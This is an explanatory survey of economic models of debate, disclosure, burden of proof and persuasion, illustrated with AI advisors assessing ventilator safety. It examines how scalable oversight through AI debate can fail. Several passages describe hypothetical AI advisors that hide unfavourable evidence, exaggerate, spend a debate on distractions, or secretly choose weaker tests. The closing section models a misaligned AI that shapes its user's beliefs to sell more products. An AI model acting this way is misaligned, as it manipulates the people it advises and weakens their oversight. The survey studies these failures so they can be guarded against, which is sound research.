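Lipman and Seppi call the general rule "believe unless refuted". Each advisor gets at least one turn, in which it claims a state and shows some evidence. The judge provisionally accepts the first claim, switches to a later speaker's claim if that speaker refutes the one she holds, and at the end believes the last claim she accepted. She needs to know that for any two conclusions she might reach, one advisor prefers the first and another prefers the second, but she doesn't need to know which advisor prefers which.

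Some false claims are impossible to refute, so the rule also includes a burden of proof. For example, no evidence could refute a false claim that a candidate can play the piano, so whoever makes that claim must have her play. With this addition, the rule leads to the truth whenever an advisor facing a false claim can find evidence that both refutes it and meets the burden of proof for the true claim. The reasoning resembles Milgrom and Roberts's. If the judge ended up believing something false, some advisor would have preferred her to believe the truth, and could have used its turn to replace the false claim with one that nobody could refute.

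Lipman notes that the condition holds when advisors can show only a fixed number of results from a longer list. With one advisor, the officer could not learn the results of all three safety tests from a single report. Suppose instead that the manufacturer's AI must state how all three tests came out, and its opponent may answer with one report. If one test failed and the AI claims three passes, the opponent shows the report of the failed test and the AI loses credibility. If the AI admits the failure, the opponent has nothing to refute. The officer learns all three results and has to check at most one report.

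But she now believes claims that nobody has proved. This is safe only if the opponent knows the facts and wants to correct false claims. An opponent that had not read the third report would not challenge a claim of three passes.

### Five aspects and time for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied a judge with too little time to hear all the evidence, and two advisors who may reveal facts but not make broader claims. The question has five aspects, each favoring one side or the other, so there are 32 possible patterns. The side that most aspects favor should win. Both advisors know the whole pattern, but each can reveal only aspects in its own favor, and the judge has time for two arguments in total. She announces in advance which arguments will win.

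Glazer and Rubinstein found the smallest number of patterns in which she must decide wrongly under each arrangement.

| Who speaks | Fewest wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One advisor, making both arguments | 4 |
| Two advisors at once, one argument each | 5 |
| Two advisors in turn, one argument each | 3 |

If a single advisor could win by showing any two favorable aspects, the judge would make ten errors, one for each pattern in which exactly two aspects favor the advisor. The judge does better by requiring both aspects to come from the same group, either aspects 1, 2 and 3 or aspects 4 and 5. An advisor with at least three favorable aspects always has two in one group, so it wins whenever it should. An advisor with exactly two favorable aspects wins wrongly only when both are in the same group, which happens in four patterns.

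An opponent that speaks at the same time makes the judge slightly worse off. Under the best rule, each advisor has an even chance of winning in ten of the patterns, which is equivalent to five errors.

When the opponent speaks second, the judge can tell it which replies will count. This is one of the best rules.

| First advisor shows aspect | Opponent wins only by showing aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
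| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose the first advisor shows aspect 2 and the opponent answers with aspect 1. If the judge saw aspect 1 on its own, she would learn only that it favors the opponent. When it comes as a reply, she also learns that the opponent could show neither aspect 3 nor aspect 5, since either would have won. After seeing two aspects she therefore knows four, and aspects 2, 3 and 5 give the first advisor a majority.

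People may reason in a way similar to this rule, even though it looks arbitrary. All five aspects carry equal weight, yet neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 answers the other. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels was better. The other side had quoted an expert's report about Tuesday, and the students could reply with a favorable report about either Wednesday or Thursday. About 69% thought Wednesday was the better reply. Replying with Thursday's report seems to concede that the other channel was better on Wednesday.

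Debate has only a small advantage over a single advisor, and that advantage depends on a rule that would be hard to explain. If the judge can use only a simple grouping, the single advisor does better. Suppose the aspects are five cities, two of them in the Far East. A debate in which the opponent must answer each city with another from the same region produces seven errors, while a single advisor who must name two cities from the same region produces four.

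Allowing claims eliminates the errors. The first advisor lists three aspects that it says are in its favor, and the opponent wins if it can prove that one of them is not. The first advisor therefore wins exactly when it has a true list to give, so the judge always decides correctly after checking at most one fact.

### Naming a winner

In proposals for debate between AI systems, the judge usually just picks a winner. In Kovařík and Carey's model, two AI debaters each choose an answer, then take turns revealing true features of the world. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to her final belief wins.

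If the question depends on no more features than each debater has turns, the best strategy is to give the true answer, because either debater could reveal everything relevant alone. With even one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

Some questions take more arguments to defend on one side than on the other. Suppose a ventilator is safe only if it passed all four of its tests, each test was equally likely to be passed or failed, and each debater has three turns. If it passed all four, the honest debater can show only three passes, and a naive judge still thinks there is a 50% chance that it is unsafe. A less naive judge would notice that the other debater needed only one failed test to win and didn't show one, and would conclude that the ventilator had passed the fourth test too. The debate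 therefore fails partly because the naive judge can't interpret the opponent's silence.

In other cases every new fact can reverse the answer. If ownership of a patent depends on whether courts have reversed the original ruling an odd or even number of times, a judge who knows about all but one possible reversal may still have no idea who owns it. Or she may be confident after each argument, then change her mind after the next.

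A dishonest debater can also use up the whole debate with a few distractions. It might quote a recall notice for the ventilator's pump, which forces the honest debater to use a turn quoting the later notice that withdrew the recall.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a test for these problems. If the result depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

Order doesn't matter when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, because each debater shows its strongest ones. The judge can still go wrong if the evidence they leave out favors one side much more than the other. Suppose the odds start even, ten weak arguments for a claim would each double the odds that it is true, and two strong arguments against it would each divide them by eight. All the evidence together favors the claim by 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1. If each side can present only two arguments, the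 judge multiplies the odds by 4 and divides them by 64, which leaves them at 16 to 1 against the claim.

In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) look for rules that reward the side with more evidence when the judge can check only a little of it. In their example, a politician asks two economists for historical cases that show whether raising the minimum wage helps or harms productivity. One economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which is which and has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so the politician can't tell who has more by seeing that they do.

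The economist with more cases has more freedom in choosing which four to present. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32 and only 70 ways to choose four from 8. The politician can exploit this by announcing a random ranking of all 36,030 sets and naming whoever presents the higher-ranked set as the winner. Each economist presents their best-ranked set, so the one with 8 cases wins only if the top-ranked set is among their 70, which has a chance of about 0.2%. If the politician asked each economist for only one case, that chance would be 8 in 40, or 20%.

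When each economist also knows which cases the other has, an even more accurate rule exists. The politician marks a small random share of the possible sets as special. A special set beats an ordinary one, and a coin tossed in advance settles each contest between two special sets. If the share is chosen well, the economist with 32 cases has about 162 special sets on average, and the other has about 0.3. The economist with more cases can then nearly always find a set that beats anything the other could present. Heckett and Conitzer show that a rule of this kind picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

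These rules would be difficult to use. With 200 historical periods, a full table of winners would have about 65 million rows and as many columns, and the politician would have to follow it regardless of what the cases contained. Even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. The rules also measure how many arguments each side has, which is useful only if the side with more arguments is right. A manufacturer with 32 favorable passages in the file would probably beat a rival with eight unfavorable ones, even if one of the eight showed that the ventilator had failed its safety test.

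## Opponents with separate or costly evidence

In the cases so far, both advisors knew the same facts and could show them for free. In most disputes, each side searches for its own evidence and may find none. If the rival's AI doesn't find the failed safety test, the hospital's purchasing officer hears of no failure and cannot tell whether the ventilator passed or the search missed the test.

### Who loses when nobody has proof

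*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which the parties make their cases to an impartial arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. This is because the arbitrator can choose which party bears the burden of proof and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

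A simple example shows the inference. Suppose half of all ventilators are safe. The manufacturer's AI finds conclusive proof of the truth in 80% of cases and the rival's AI in 40%, and neither can prove that it found nothing. Out of 100 ventilators:

1. 50 are safe. The manufacturer's AI proves this for 40 of them and has nothing to show for the other 10. The rival's AI keeps quiet about all 50.
2. 50 are unsafe. The rival's AI proves this for 20 and has nothing to show for the other 30. The manufacturer's AI keeps quiet about all 50.
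3. The officer therefore hears nothing about 40 ventilators, of which only 10 are safe. She should turn them all down, and she will be wrong about 10 in 100.

The burden of proof falls on the manufacturer because its AI would probably have had proof if the ventilator were safe. An investigator who found the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two AIs' rates, would also leave 40 cases open. But the ventilator would be safe in half of those cases and unsafe in the other half, so the officer would be wrong about 20.

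The advantage comes from the difference in how often the two sides find proof. If each AI found proof 60% of the time, the officer would face even odds when both were silent, and she would make the same 20 errors as with the investigator. Shin (1996), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the result to increasing returns, meaning that improving a party's information helps more the better informed that party already is. In the example, with the rival's AI at 40%, raising the manufacturer's AI from 0% to 40% does not reduce the officer's 30 errors. Each further ten points removes five errors, whereas improving an investigator removes five errors per ten points from the start.

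In this example, the rival adds nothing to what the manufacturer's AI would have shown alone. The officer could turn down every ventilator that the manufacturer's AI failed to prove safe, and she would again make 10 errors. The rival helps if she starts out favorable to the product. Suppose 80 ventilators in 100 are safe. With the manufacturer's AI alone, she sees no evidence about 16 safe machines and all 20 unsafe ones, so she turns them down and makes 16 errors. If the rival's AI exposes 8 of the unsafe machines, she sees no evidence about 16 safe machines and 12 unsafe ones. She now buys these, which puts the burden of proof on the rival, and makes 12 errors. The investigator would do better still, with 8 errors, but if the rival's AI were a better searcher than the manufacturer's, the officer would make only 4.

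Here the judge needs to know how good each advisor is at finding proof, whereas she needed to know little about the advisors when the opponent was sure to know the facts. If the officer in the first example mixed up the two AIs and put the burden of proof on the rival, she would buy all 40 of the ventilators she heard nothing about and be wrong about 30 of them.

Giving one side the burden of proof can also make that side more likely to have evidence, which justifies giving it the burden. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026), each party decides how hard to search for evidence. The side that loses if neither discloses anything searches harder, so it is more likely to have proof, and its silence counts against it. When the case starts out close to even, there are two equilibria, and a different side bears the burden in each.

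When the judge's decision is a matter of degree, adding an opponent can lead the first advisor to disclose less. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the first advisor wants a high guess but is ignorant of the number 25% of the time. Alone, it hides everything below 1/3. Suppose an opponent then joins that wants a low guess and is also ignorant 25% of the time, independently. If neither speaks, the opponent may be hiding a high number, so the judge's guess rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the first advisor now hides everything below 1/2. Kartik and colleagues prove that opposed advisors who may hold the same piece of evidence always disclose less than they would alone, even when disclosure is free. The judge still gains in this example because the opponent reveals three quarters of the numbers that the first advisor hides. She learns the number in 75% of cases, up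 from 50%.

### What each side expects from the other's evidence

Kartik and colleagues mainly study advisors with separate evidence, such as two laboratories that each run their own test on the same ventilator. The results are related only because both depend on how good the machine is. Each advisor wants to push the judge's belief as far as possible in one direction, and either may have no result.

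If messages are free, adding a second advisor doesn't change what the first discloses, and the judge only gains another source. Each advisor discloses more than it would alone if concealment is penalized, and less if disclosure is costly. These results hold whether the advisors want the same thing or opposite things.

The explanation begins with the fact that when two people hold different beliefs, each expects new evidence, on average, to move the other's belief toward their own. Suppose an advisor has seen a result that leaves it 50% confident that the ventilator is reliable. It says nothing, and the judge, interpreting the silence, puts the probability at 30%. Another test is coming, which will be favorable with probability 0.8 if the ventilator is reliable and 0.4 if it isn't. A favorable result would raise the judge's belief to 46%, and an unfavorable one would lower it to 12.5%. The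 judge gives a favorable result a 52% chance, so she expects her belief to stay at 30% on average. The advisor gives it a 60% chance, so it expects her belief to rise to 32.7% on average.

Now suppose disclosure has a cost equal to 20 points of the judge's belief. Without a second test, the advisor is indifferent. Showing its result moves the judge to 50%, which is worth 30 after the cost, and staying silent is also worth 30. If a second test is coming, the advisor stays silent, because the test raises the expected value of silence to 32.7 but leaves the value of disclosure at 30. Disclosure gains nothing because, once the advisor has shown its result, it and the judge hold the same belief, so the advisor expects the test to leave the judge's belief unchanged on average.

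A penalty for concealment reverses the positions, so the marginal advisor's belief is now lower than the judge's. The advisor privately believes 30%, while the judge believes 50% after silence. With a penalty of 20 points and no second test, silence and disclosure are both worth 30 to the advisor. The advisor expects the second test to lower the judge's belief to 46.7% on average, which makes silence worth only 26.7, so it discloses. With neither cost nor penalty, the marginal advisor and the judge already hold the same belief, so there is no gap for the other side's evidence to close.

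An opponent that wants the judge's belief to be low reasons the same way, but in the opposite direction. If disclosure is costly, it too expects the other advisor's evidence to do part of what its own disclosure would do, which is to lower the judge's belief. This differs from free riding, where one party leaves a shared task to another, because the two advisors want opposite things.

The information lost when advisors stay silent more often can outweigh what the second advisor contributes. Kartik and colleagues give an example with a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each advisor has evidence in 80% of cases. That evidence is conclusive 30% of the time, and otherwise it points the right way 70% of the time. Disclosing it lowers an advisor's payoff by 0.36, on a scale where the judge's belief runs from 0 to 1.

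In the judge's best equilibrium with a single advisor, the advisor shows all its favorable evidence. Showing partial evidence takes her belief to 0.7, which is worth 0.34 to the advisor after the cost of disclosure, while silence would leave her belief at 0.307. When an opponent that shows only conclusive proof is added, an advisor with partial evidence expects silence to be worth 0.341, slightly more than disclosure, so it stays quiet. In the only equilibrium with two opposed advisors, each shows only conclusive proof. The judge's average squared error is then 0.19, slightly worse than the 0.1864 she had with one advisor but better than the 0.25 she would have with none.

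Raising the cost of disclosure can then help her. At a cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which one advisor no longer discloses even conclusive proof. The other advisor again behaves as if it were alone, and her error returns to 0.1864.

The second source can also be information the judge looks up herself. Kartik and colleagues point out that if disclosure is costly for her one advisor, she may do better to commit in advance not to look up a little free information. Where the law instead punishes concealment, as it does when prosecutors withhold evidence from the defense, more advisors can only help.

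The cost of proof can keep the judge from learning the true value even when both parties know it. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) models two opposed parties who both know the value and can each prove it at a cost. A party offers proof only if it would move the judge's decision by more than that cost. Suppose the value lies between 0 and 1, with a probability density that peaks at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero at both ends. If proof costs each party 0.1, both stay silent when the value is between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens in 36% of cases, and the judge guesses 0.5.

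If she refuses to hear the party that wants a low figure, the other party stays silent only when the value is below 0.3, because she now guesses 0.2 if it says nothing. It is silent in 18% of cases, and her average squared error falls from 0.0011 to 0.0009. Barring one side puts the burden of proof on the other and shifts silence to values that seldom occur. Emons and Fluet note that when reporting is free, a judge in Shin's game gains nothing by barring one side.

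### Picking from both ends

In the example with ten tests, each test has a 0.8 probability of favoring the claim if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. One favorable result chosen by the advisor gave the judge almost no information. Suppose an opponent has the same ten results and may also show one.

If the claim is false, the opponent almost always has an unfavorable result to show. If the claim is true, it still has one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. After one favorable and one unfavorable result, the judge's belief in the claim is

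0.8926 / (0.8926 + 0.9938) ≈ 47.3%,

where the two figures are the chances that ten tests include at least one of each kind when the claim is true and when it is false. She began at 50%. The opponent's silence would tell her far more than its evidence, since ten favorable results are 1,024 times as likely if the claim is true. But she meets that silence in only about 5% of cases.

A naive judge who takes both results at face value ends at 40%, about 7 points too low. With only the advisor's result, she would have ended at 66.7%, more than 16 points too high. The opponent therefore roughly halves the error her naivety causes.

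If a judge corrects for selection, her accuracy depends on how many reports she can check and who chooses them. The table shows how often she decides correctly when each side fills its places with the results that best support its case. If she could check all ten reports, she would be right 91% of the time.

| Reports the judge checks | Advisor picks all | Each side picks half | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
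| 2 | 52% | 55% | 74% |
| 4 | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| 6 | 90% | 83% | 86% |

The officer learns slightly more from splitting the reports between the manufacturer's AI and an opponent when she checks two, but she learns more from asking the manufacturer's AI for six passes when she checks six, provided she knows that there were ten tests. She learns most when one side runs out of helpful results. A false claim yields only four passes on average, so the manufacturer's AI usually can't show six. Even when the claim is true, an opponent asked for three failures can show them about a third of the time.

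Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modeled this contrast as a choice between two statistics. The adversarial judge relies on the difference between the most favorable pieces of evidence each side produces, while a neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is impartial, and Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither regime is always better.

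It is a standard result in statistics that the two most extreme measurements of a quantity can give a better estimate than the average of all the measurements. Suppose a judge has ten measurements and takes the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. If every error up to some fixed limit is equally likely, the midpoint is typically about a third closer to the truth than the average of all ten, because the extremes indicate where the limits lie. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average is better, because the extremes are then mostly flukes.

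### Cross-examination

An opponent with no evidence of its own can still challenge the other side's evidence. Lawyers do this through cross-examination, and a rival's AI could do it by asking the manufacturer's AI what else it read. Fluet and Lanzi study when such questions help the judge.

In the model, a plaintiff and a defendant search for evidence on a yes-or-no issue. The first piece of evidence is a fallible guide to the truth. Sometimes there is also a second piece, which settles the issue. A plaintiff who finds both may show a favorable first piece and hide an unfavorable second one. If the defendant has found the second piece, he produces it. If he hasn't, he can question the plaintiff for signs that evidence is missing. The answers are truthful but inconclusive, so questioning may make an honest plaintiff look evasive or fail to expose a dishonest one.

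The defendant's lawyer chooses the questions and wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the lawyer does best by choosing questions that make more of the honest plaintiffs fail, until a failure is only just enough to persuade the judge to rule against the plaintiff. At that point, exactly half of the plaintiffs who fail deserved to win.

If the parties' evidence stayed the same, ruling against those plaintiffs wouldn't change the judge's accuracy, because half of them deserved to win. She would make fewer errors in the plaintiff's favor, but the same number of additional errors in the defendant's favor.

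But the parties respond by gathering less evidence, which lowers accuracy. The plaintiff has less reason to look for evidence that may not survive questioning, and the defendant has less reason to look for counterevidence when questioning may be enough to discredit the plaintiff's evidence.

The remedy in common-law trials is redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks further questions. The lawyer can separate out any answers that counted as a failure but point to honesty on closer inspection. The cross-examiner expects this and asks only questions whose damage redirect can't undo. Fluet and Lanzi show that the judge then learns as much as if she had chosen the questions herself. In their numerical example, the two sides start with equal chances, the first piece of evidence is right 70% of the time, and the second exists in half of all cases.

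| | No questioning | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 85.6% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| Defendant finds the evidence | 50.3% | 30.8% | 41.2% |
| Honest plaintiff fails | – | 44.0% | 4.8% |
| Concealing plaintiff fails | – | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Correct decisions | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

A judge with direct access to the evidence would be right 85% of the time. The right of reply reduces false alarms far more than detections, and it restores most of the plaintiff's effort.

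The gain over no questioning is small, though, and can disappear. Fluet and Lanzi repeat the calculation with questions that more readily make a witness look dishonest than honest. Accuracy is then 71.7% with cross-examination alone and 76.0% when redirect is added, and the judge would do best to allow neither. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a procedure should either have no cross-examination or pair it with redirect or questions from the court.

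### When lies are expensive but possible

So far in this section, the advisors could hide evidence but not fake it. A weaker assumption is that they can fake it at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. For instance, an expert witness might charge more for testimony that is further from the truth.

In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2009) study a judge who must set damages when both parties know the correct amount. Testifying has a fixed cost, and misstating the amount by d costs a further d²/2. In the equilibrium they study, at most one party testifies. Neither does when the correct amount is close to what the judge expected in advance, because testifying isn't worth the fixed cost. When it is further away, the party that the facts favor testifies and exaggerates.

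Exaggeration is unavoidable because the first small step away from the truth costs almost nothing, while every dollar the judge believes is worth a dollar. The lie grows until the next dollar of it would cost a dollar, so it never exceeds 1. The judge can work this out and correct for it. Suppose she expected damages of 10 and testifying costs 1. Both sides stay silent if the true figure is between 9 and 11, and she awards 10. If the plaintiff claims 13, she infers that the true figure is

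13 − 1 + e^−(13 − 10 − 1) ≈ 12.14,

and awards exactly that. The lie doesn't mislead her, but the plaintiff has spent money on it.

If the judge could summon witnesses, she would need only one. A party required to testify would exaggerate, but she would correct for it and learn the true figure, even when it was between 9 and 11. Letting two parties choose whether to testify saves them expense but leads to errors in that middle range. A judge who cares a great deal about accuracy should therefore summon someone. Summoning both parties has a different benefit, because each distorts the evidence less when both testify than when one testifies alone (Emons and Fluet, *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*).

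This orderly correction depends on the judge choosing from a continuous scale. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) gives her only two options. Two opposed advisors know exactly how the options compare, and each can misreport at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. In some equilibria the judge still always chooses correctly, but these are fragile because they require her to explain certain unexpected pairs of reports by supposing that an advisor lied to its own disadvantage.

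In the equilibria that survive Vaccari's tests, each advisor sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, unpredictably. When the two reports recommend different options, the judge knows that at least one is false and that the truth lies somewhere between them. She assigns the burden of proof according to each advisor's stakes and cost of lying. If these are the same for both, she follows the more extreme report. She can't always infer the truth from the reports, so she sometimes chooses wrongly even though the two opposed advisors both know the answer. Raising the cost of lying for either advisor makes the other reveal more.

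## Advisors who choose what to find out

In most cases so far, the advisor already had the evidence or found it with a fixed probability. But advisors often decide which tests to run and how hard to look. A manufacturer can commission a strict safety test or a lenient one, and that choice limits what the judge can learn even if the manufacturer publishes every result.

### A prosecutor who picks the test

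In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 60 of every 100 convicted by choosing the right public investigation.

No investigation can do better than 60. Bayes' rule requires the judge's posterior beliefs, averaged over all results, to equal her prior of 0.3. If she convicts a share s of defendants, and each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, the average is at least 0.5s. So

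0.5s ≤ 0.3, which gives s ≤ 0.6.

To reach that limit, the prosecutor must leave the judge certain that the defendants she acquits are innocent, since any remaining suspicion of them could have helped to convict someone else. The judge must also be exactly 50% sure that those she convicts are guilty, since she needs no more than that to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the first property holds generally: whenever the judge takes the action the advisor likes least, she is certain that it is the right one.

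They find the best test by plotting the advisor's payoff against the judge's belief. A test *splits* a belief into several others that average to it. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the belief is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Splitting a belief p below 0.5 into 0 and 0.5 produces a conviction with probability 2p, so a belief of 0.3 is worth 0.6 to the prosecutor instead of 0. At 0.5 or above, the prosecutor already gets a conviction and has no reason to test further.

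### A defender who can test further

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defense attorney who wants acquittals and can also order tests. Working alone, the attorney would order none, because the judge would acquit everyone based on her prior alone.

After the prosecutor's test, the judge is about to convict a group of 60 defendants, 30 of them guilty. The defender can now prevent this by ordering a further test that identifies one guilty defendant and reveals nothing about the rest. The other 59 then include only 29 guilty people, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor would then want a test that identifies one innocent defendant, because the remaining 58 would include 29 guilty people and the judge would convict them all. Each test settles one more case, and one side always wants another test as long as any case is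 uncertain.

The two attorneys choose their tests at the same time, so this exchange takes place only in their reasoning. We can check each belief the judge might end up with:

- If it is above 0 but below 0.5, she acquits. The prosecutor gains by splitting it into 0 and 0.5.
- If it is at least 0.5 but below 1, she convicts. The defender gains by splitting it into 1 and a belief just below 0.5.
- If it is 0 or 1, no test can change it.

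With both attorneys, the only stable outcome is that the judge becomes certain about every defendant. She convicts the 30 who are guilty and is right about all 100. With either attorney alone, she would have been right about 70.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that the same check works in general. With two or more advisors, a set of beliefs can arise in equilibrium if and only if no advisor would gain by splitting any of those beliefs. If the advisors' payoffs sum to zero and are sufficiently nonlinear, the judge learns everything in every equilibrium.

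"Sufficiently nonlinear" means that for any two states, some split of a belief between them changes an advisor's average payoff. A yes-or-no decision usually meets this condition, because the payoff jumps when the judge changes her mind. But if a manufacturer's sales rise in a straight line with buyers' confidence, as in Onuchic's model, tests don't change average sales. Neither the manufacturer nor its rival then gains from testing, and they may run no tests. The condition can also fail for only some pairs of states. If the officer would reject a ventilator for either an electrical or a mechanical fault, neither side has a reason to find out which fault it has, but she doesn't need to know which one to make her decision.

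The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the tests. They are free, and each advisor can run any test, including one that builds on the other's results, as the defender's did. The advisors have no private information when they choose their tests. The judge sees which tests they chose and can absorb all the results without effort, so neither side can bury the other's evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica find the same equilibrium outcomes if each advisor sees its own result in private and then sends a verifiable message about it, so the results needn't be public.

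Rival laboratories usually can't build on each other's tests, because each has its own samples and errors. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) shows that competition leads to full revelation even if the errors are independent. Either side can always run a conclusive test, so each can guarantee itself at least the result that test would give. In the courtroom, the prosecutor can secure at least 30 convictions on average and the defender can hold the average to at most 30, so the average is exactly 30. If any uncertainty remained, one side could exploit it to do better. When the judge has only two options, the advisors' stakes don't have to be equal, because each side cares only about how often it wins.

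But the advisors need a wide choice of tests. Ravindran and Cui find that if only a few are available, adding an opponent can leave the judge with less information. A version of their result still holds if each side has a single kind of trial it can repeat as often as it likes.

### Interests the two sides share

Opponents may also share an interest. In another example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the court must decide whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defender an acquittal, but neither wants terrorist groups to learn about the CIA's methods. Let c measure how much the attorneys care about this secrecy. When c is between 4 and 25, the beliefs that survive are those that are at most 1/2 − 1/√c or at least 1/2 + 1/√c.

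If c is 16, the judge may end up at 25% or 75%, and neither side will order a test to settle the matter. If she starts at 30%, the least informative equilibrium leaves her at 25% nine times in ten and at 75% otherwise. She is right in 75% of cases, compared with 70% if nobody ran any tests.

With two advisors, full revelation is always an equilibrium, even if both would dislike it. If each expects the other to reveal everything, neither can prevent full revelation. Gentzkow and Kamenica find this prediction unappealing and suggest looking at the least informative equilibrium instead.

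A second advisor can also make things worse when the two have the same interests. Suppose one fact is important to the judge and another is trivial. Both advisors want her to know the important fact, but only if she doesn't learn the trivial one. A single advisor would reveal only the important fact. With two advisors, there is an equilibrium in which both reveal only the trivial fact. Neither can take back what the other has revealed, and once the judge knows the trivial fact, neither gains by adding the important one.

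### Paying advocates to search

Tests usually take effort, so a judge may also have to motivate her advisors to run them. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why two paid advocates may search harder than one neutral investigator. Their argument applies when the judge can't observe effort and can base pay only on the final decision.

Suppose a hospital can expand its use of a ventilator, withdraw it, or leave things as they are. It should expand use if there is only favorable evidence and withdraw the ventilator if there is only unfavorable evidence. If it finds both kinds or neither, it should change nothing. Searching for either kind costs $1,000 and succeeds 30% of the time.

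The hospital could pay one investigator a fee whenever the decision changes. One search produces a change 30% of the time. Two searches produce a change only when exactly one succeeds, because two findings cancel out, and this happens 42% of the time. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the fee must be about $8,330 to make it worthwhile for the investigator. The hospital then pays $3,500 on average for $2,000 worth of work. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no fee would be high enough, since a second search wouldn't make a change any more likely.

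The hospital could instead hire one advocate for expansion and another for withdrawal, and pay each only if its side wins. An advocate that searches would win 21% of the time, and one that doesn't would never win. A fee of about $4,760 per win is enough to get both to search, and the two together would receive $2,000 on average, which just covers their work. Neither advocate has to search for evidence that would cancel its own.

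Both arrangements give someone a reason to hide evidence. Whenever the investigator had both kinds of findings, it would hide one to collect the fee. With these figures, that happens in 9% of cases, and each time the hospital makes a change it shouldn't. Two advocates would reveal both findings, since each would show the one that helps it.

An advocate, however, will hide anything it finds that hurts its own side. Suppose the opponent finds a damaging report 60% of the time, and the manufacturer's AI independently finds it 50% of the time. The hospital would see the report 80% of the time if both handed over what they found, but only 60% of the time if the manufacturer's AI hides it. This loss is small if the opponent is good at searching, and large if only the manufacturer is likely to have the report.

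The result does not seem to depend on the restriction on pay, which rules out a hospital paying an investigator for each piece of evidence. *Partisan Advocates* studies contracts that reward the information provided as well as the decision, and still finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they compete.

### Searching in secret

The prosecutor's test was public, but an officer usually can't see which searches an AI ran before it answered her. In *Covert learning and disclosure*, Escudé (2026) studies an advisor who chooses a test in secret and can prove only some of what it finds.

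Suppose one ventilator design in four is suitable for intensive care. The officer buys one unit if she is at least 40% confident that a design is suitable, three units if she is at least 80% confident, and none otherwise. If the AI's test were public, the AI would choose a test that left her either 0% or 80% confident. She would be 80% confident in 31% of cases and buy 0.94 units on average.

Now suppose the test is secret, and the AI can either say nothing or show a certificate proving that the design is at least 50% likely to be suitable. If the officer took the certificate to mean 80%, the AI would switch, without her knowing, to a weaker test that left it only 50% sure but let more designs earn the certificate. So she has to take the certificate to mean 50%, the lowest probability it allows, and silence to mean 0. The AI then chooses a test that leads to exactly those two beliefs.

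The officer's skepticism therefore lets her learn everything the AI found out, but it doesn't make the AI find out as much as it could. The AI had no reason to become more than 50% sure that a design was suitable, so half of the certified designs she buys are unsuitable.

A stricter form of proof can do that. The table shows how the AI's choice of test depends on what it can prove.

| What the AI can prove | Confidence after the best proof it uses | How often it has that proof | Average units sold |
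|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| At least 50% or at least 90% | 90% | 28% | 0.83 |
| Only complete certainty | 100% | 25% | 0.75 |

Adding a 90% certificate benefits the AI's supplier, because the officer can now trust a stronger claim. She does best if the only credible proof is conclusive. The AI then has to establish the truth to make any sale, and she always learns it. Escudé proves that such rules lead to full learning for any advisor that always benefits from a higher belief, provided it gains from proving the best news. If the advisor can't prove anything that would improve on the judge's prior belief, there is an equilibrium in which it learns nothing and tells her nothing.

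These results assume the AI can run any test for free. If conclusive proof were very expensive or impossible to obtain, an officer who insisted on it might hear nothing, even about good ventilators.

### One misaligned AI or several

Computer scientists have recently used these models to study *misaligned* AI systems, whose aims differ from those of their users. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the prosecutor example to several yes-or-no questions at once. For instance, an officer might decide whether to buy each of six products. She wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, but the AI's goal is to get her to buy as many products as possible. The AI knows which products are good and commits to a rule for what it will tell her.

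Suppose there are n products and she would make R₀ correct decisions on average without the AI. If the AI uses a rule that is best for itself, the number she gets right is at most

(n + R₀) / 2.

So even if the AI picks the best of these rules for her, it removes at most half of her errors. Since she can always get at least half the decisions right on her own, her score rises by at most 50%. If the products' qualities are independent, the AI treats each product as the prosecutor treats a defendant, and she gains nothing. When the qualities are related, a message that promotes one product may have to reveal something about another. In Yachbes and Tardos's example with six products, her correct decisions rise from 3.1 to only 3.9, although the AI knows all six answers.

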